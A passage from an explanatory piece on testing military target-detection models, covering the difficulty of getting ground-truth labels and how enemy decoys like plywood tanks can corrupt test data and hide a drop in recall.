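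Some labels cannot come from video. It may take an intercepted message or a search on the ground to learn whether a van carries soldiers, and the answer may never become clear. An army at peace has no fresh enemy targets to label. It can test on captured vehicles or replicas, which show what a new kind of armour looks like to the camera but not how common it is or where the enemy will drive it.

The enemy can also tamper with the sample. The National Academies committee warned that camouflage, concealment and deception can corrupt training data and labels. They can corrupt test data too. Suppose recall has fallen to 0.70, but 10 of the 43 targets are plywood tanks that the detector finds and the labellers accept as real. The detector then misses about 10 of the 33 real targets on average, one fewer than the number needed to raise the alarm. The chance of catching the drop falls from 79% to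 40%. To prevent this, the team would have to confirm some targets from the ground or from wrecks, which takes longer still.
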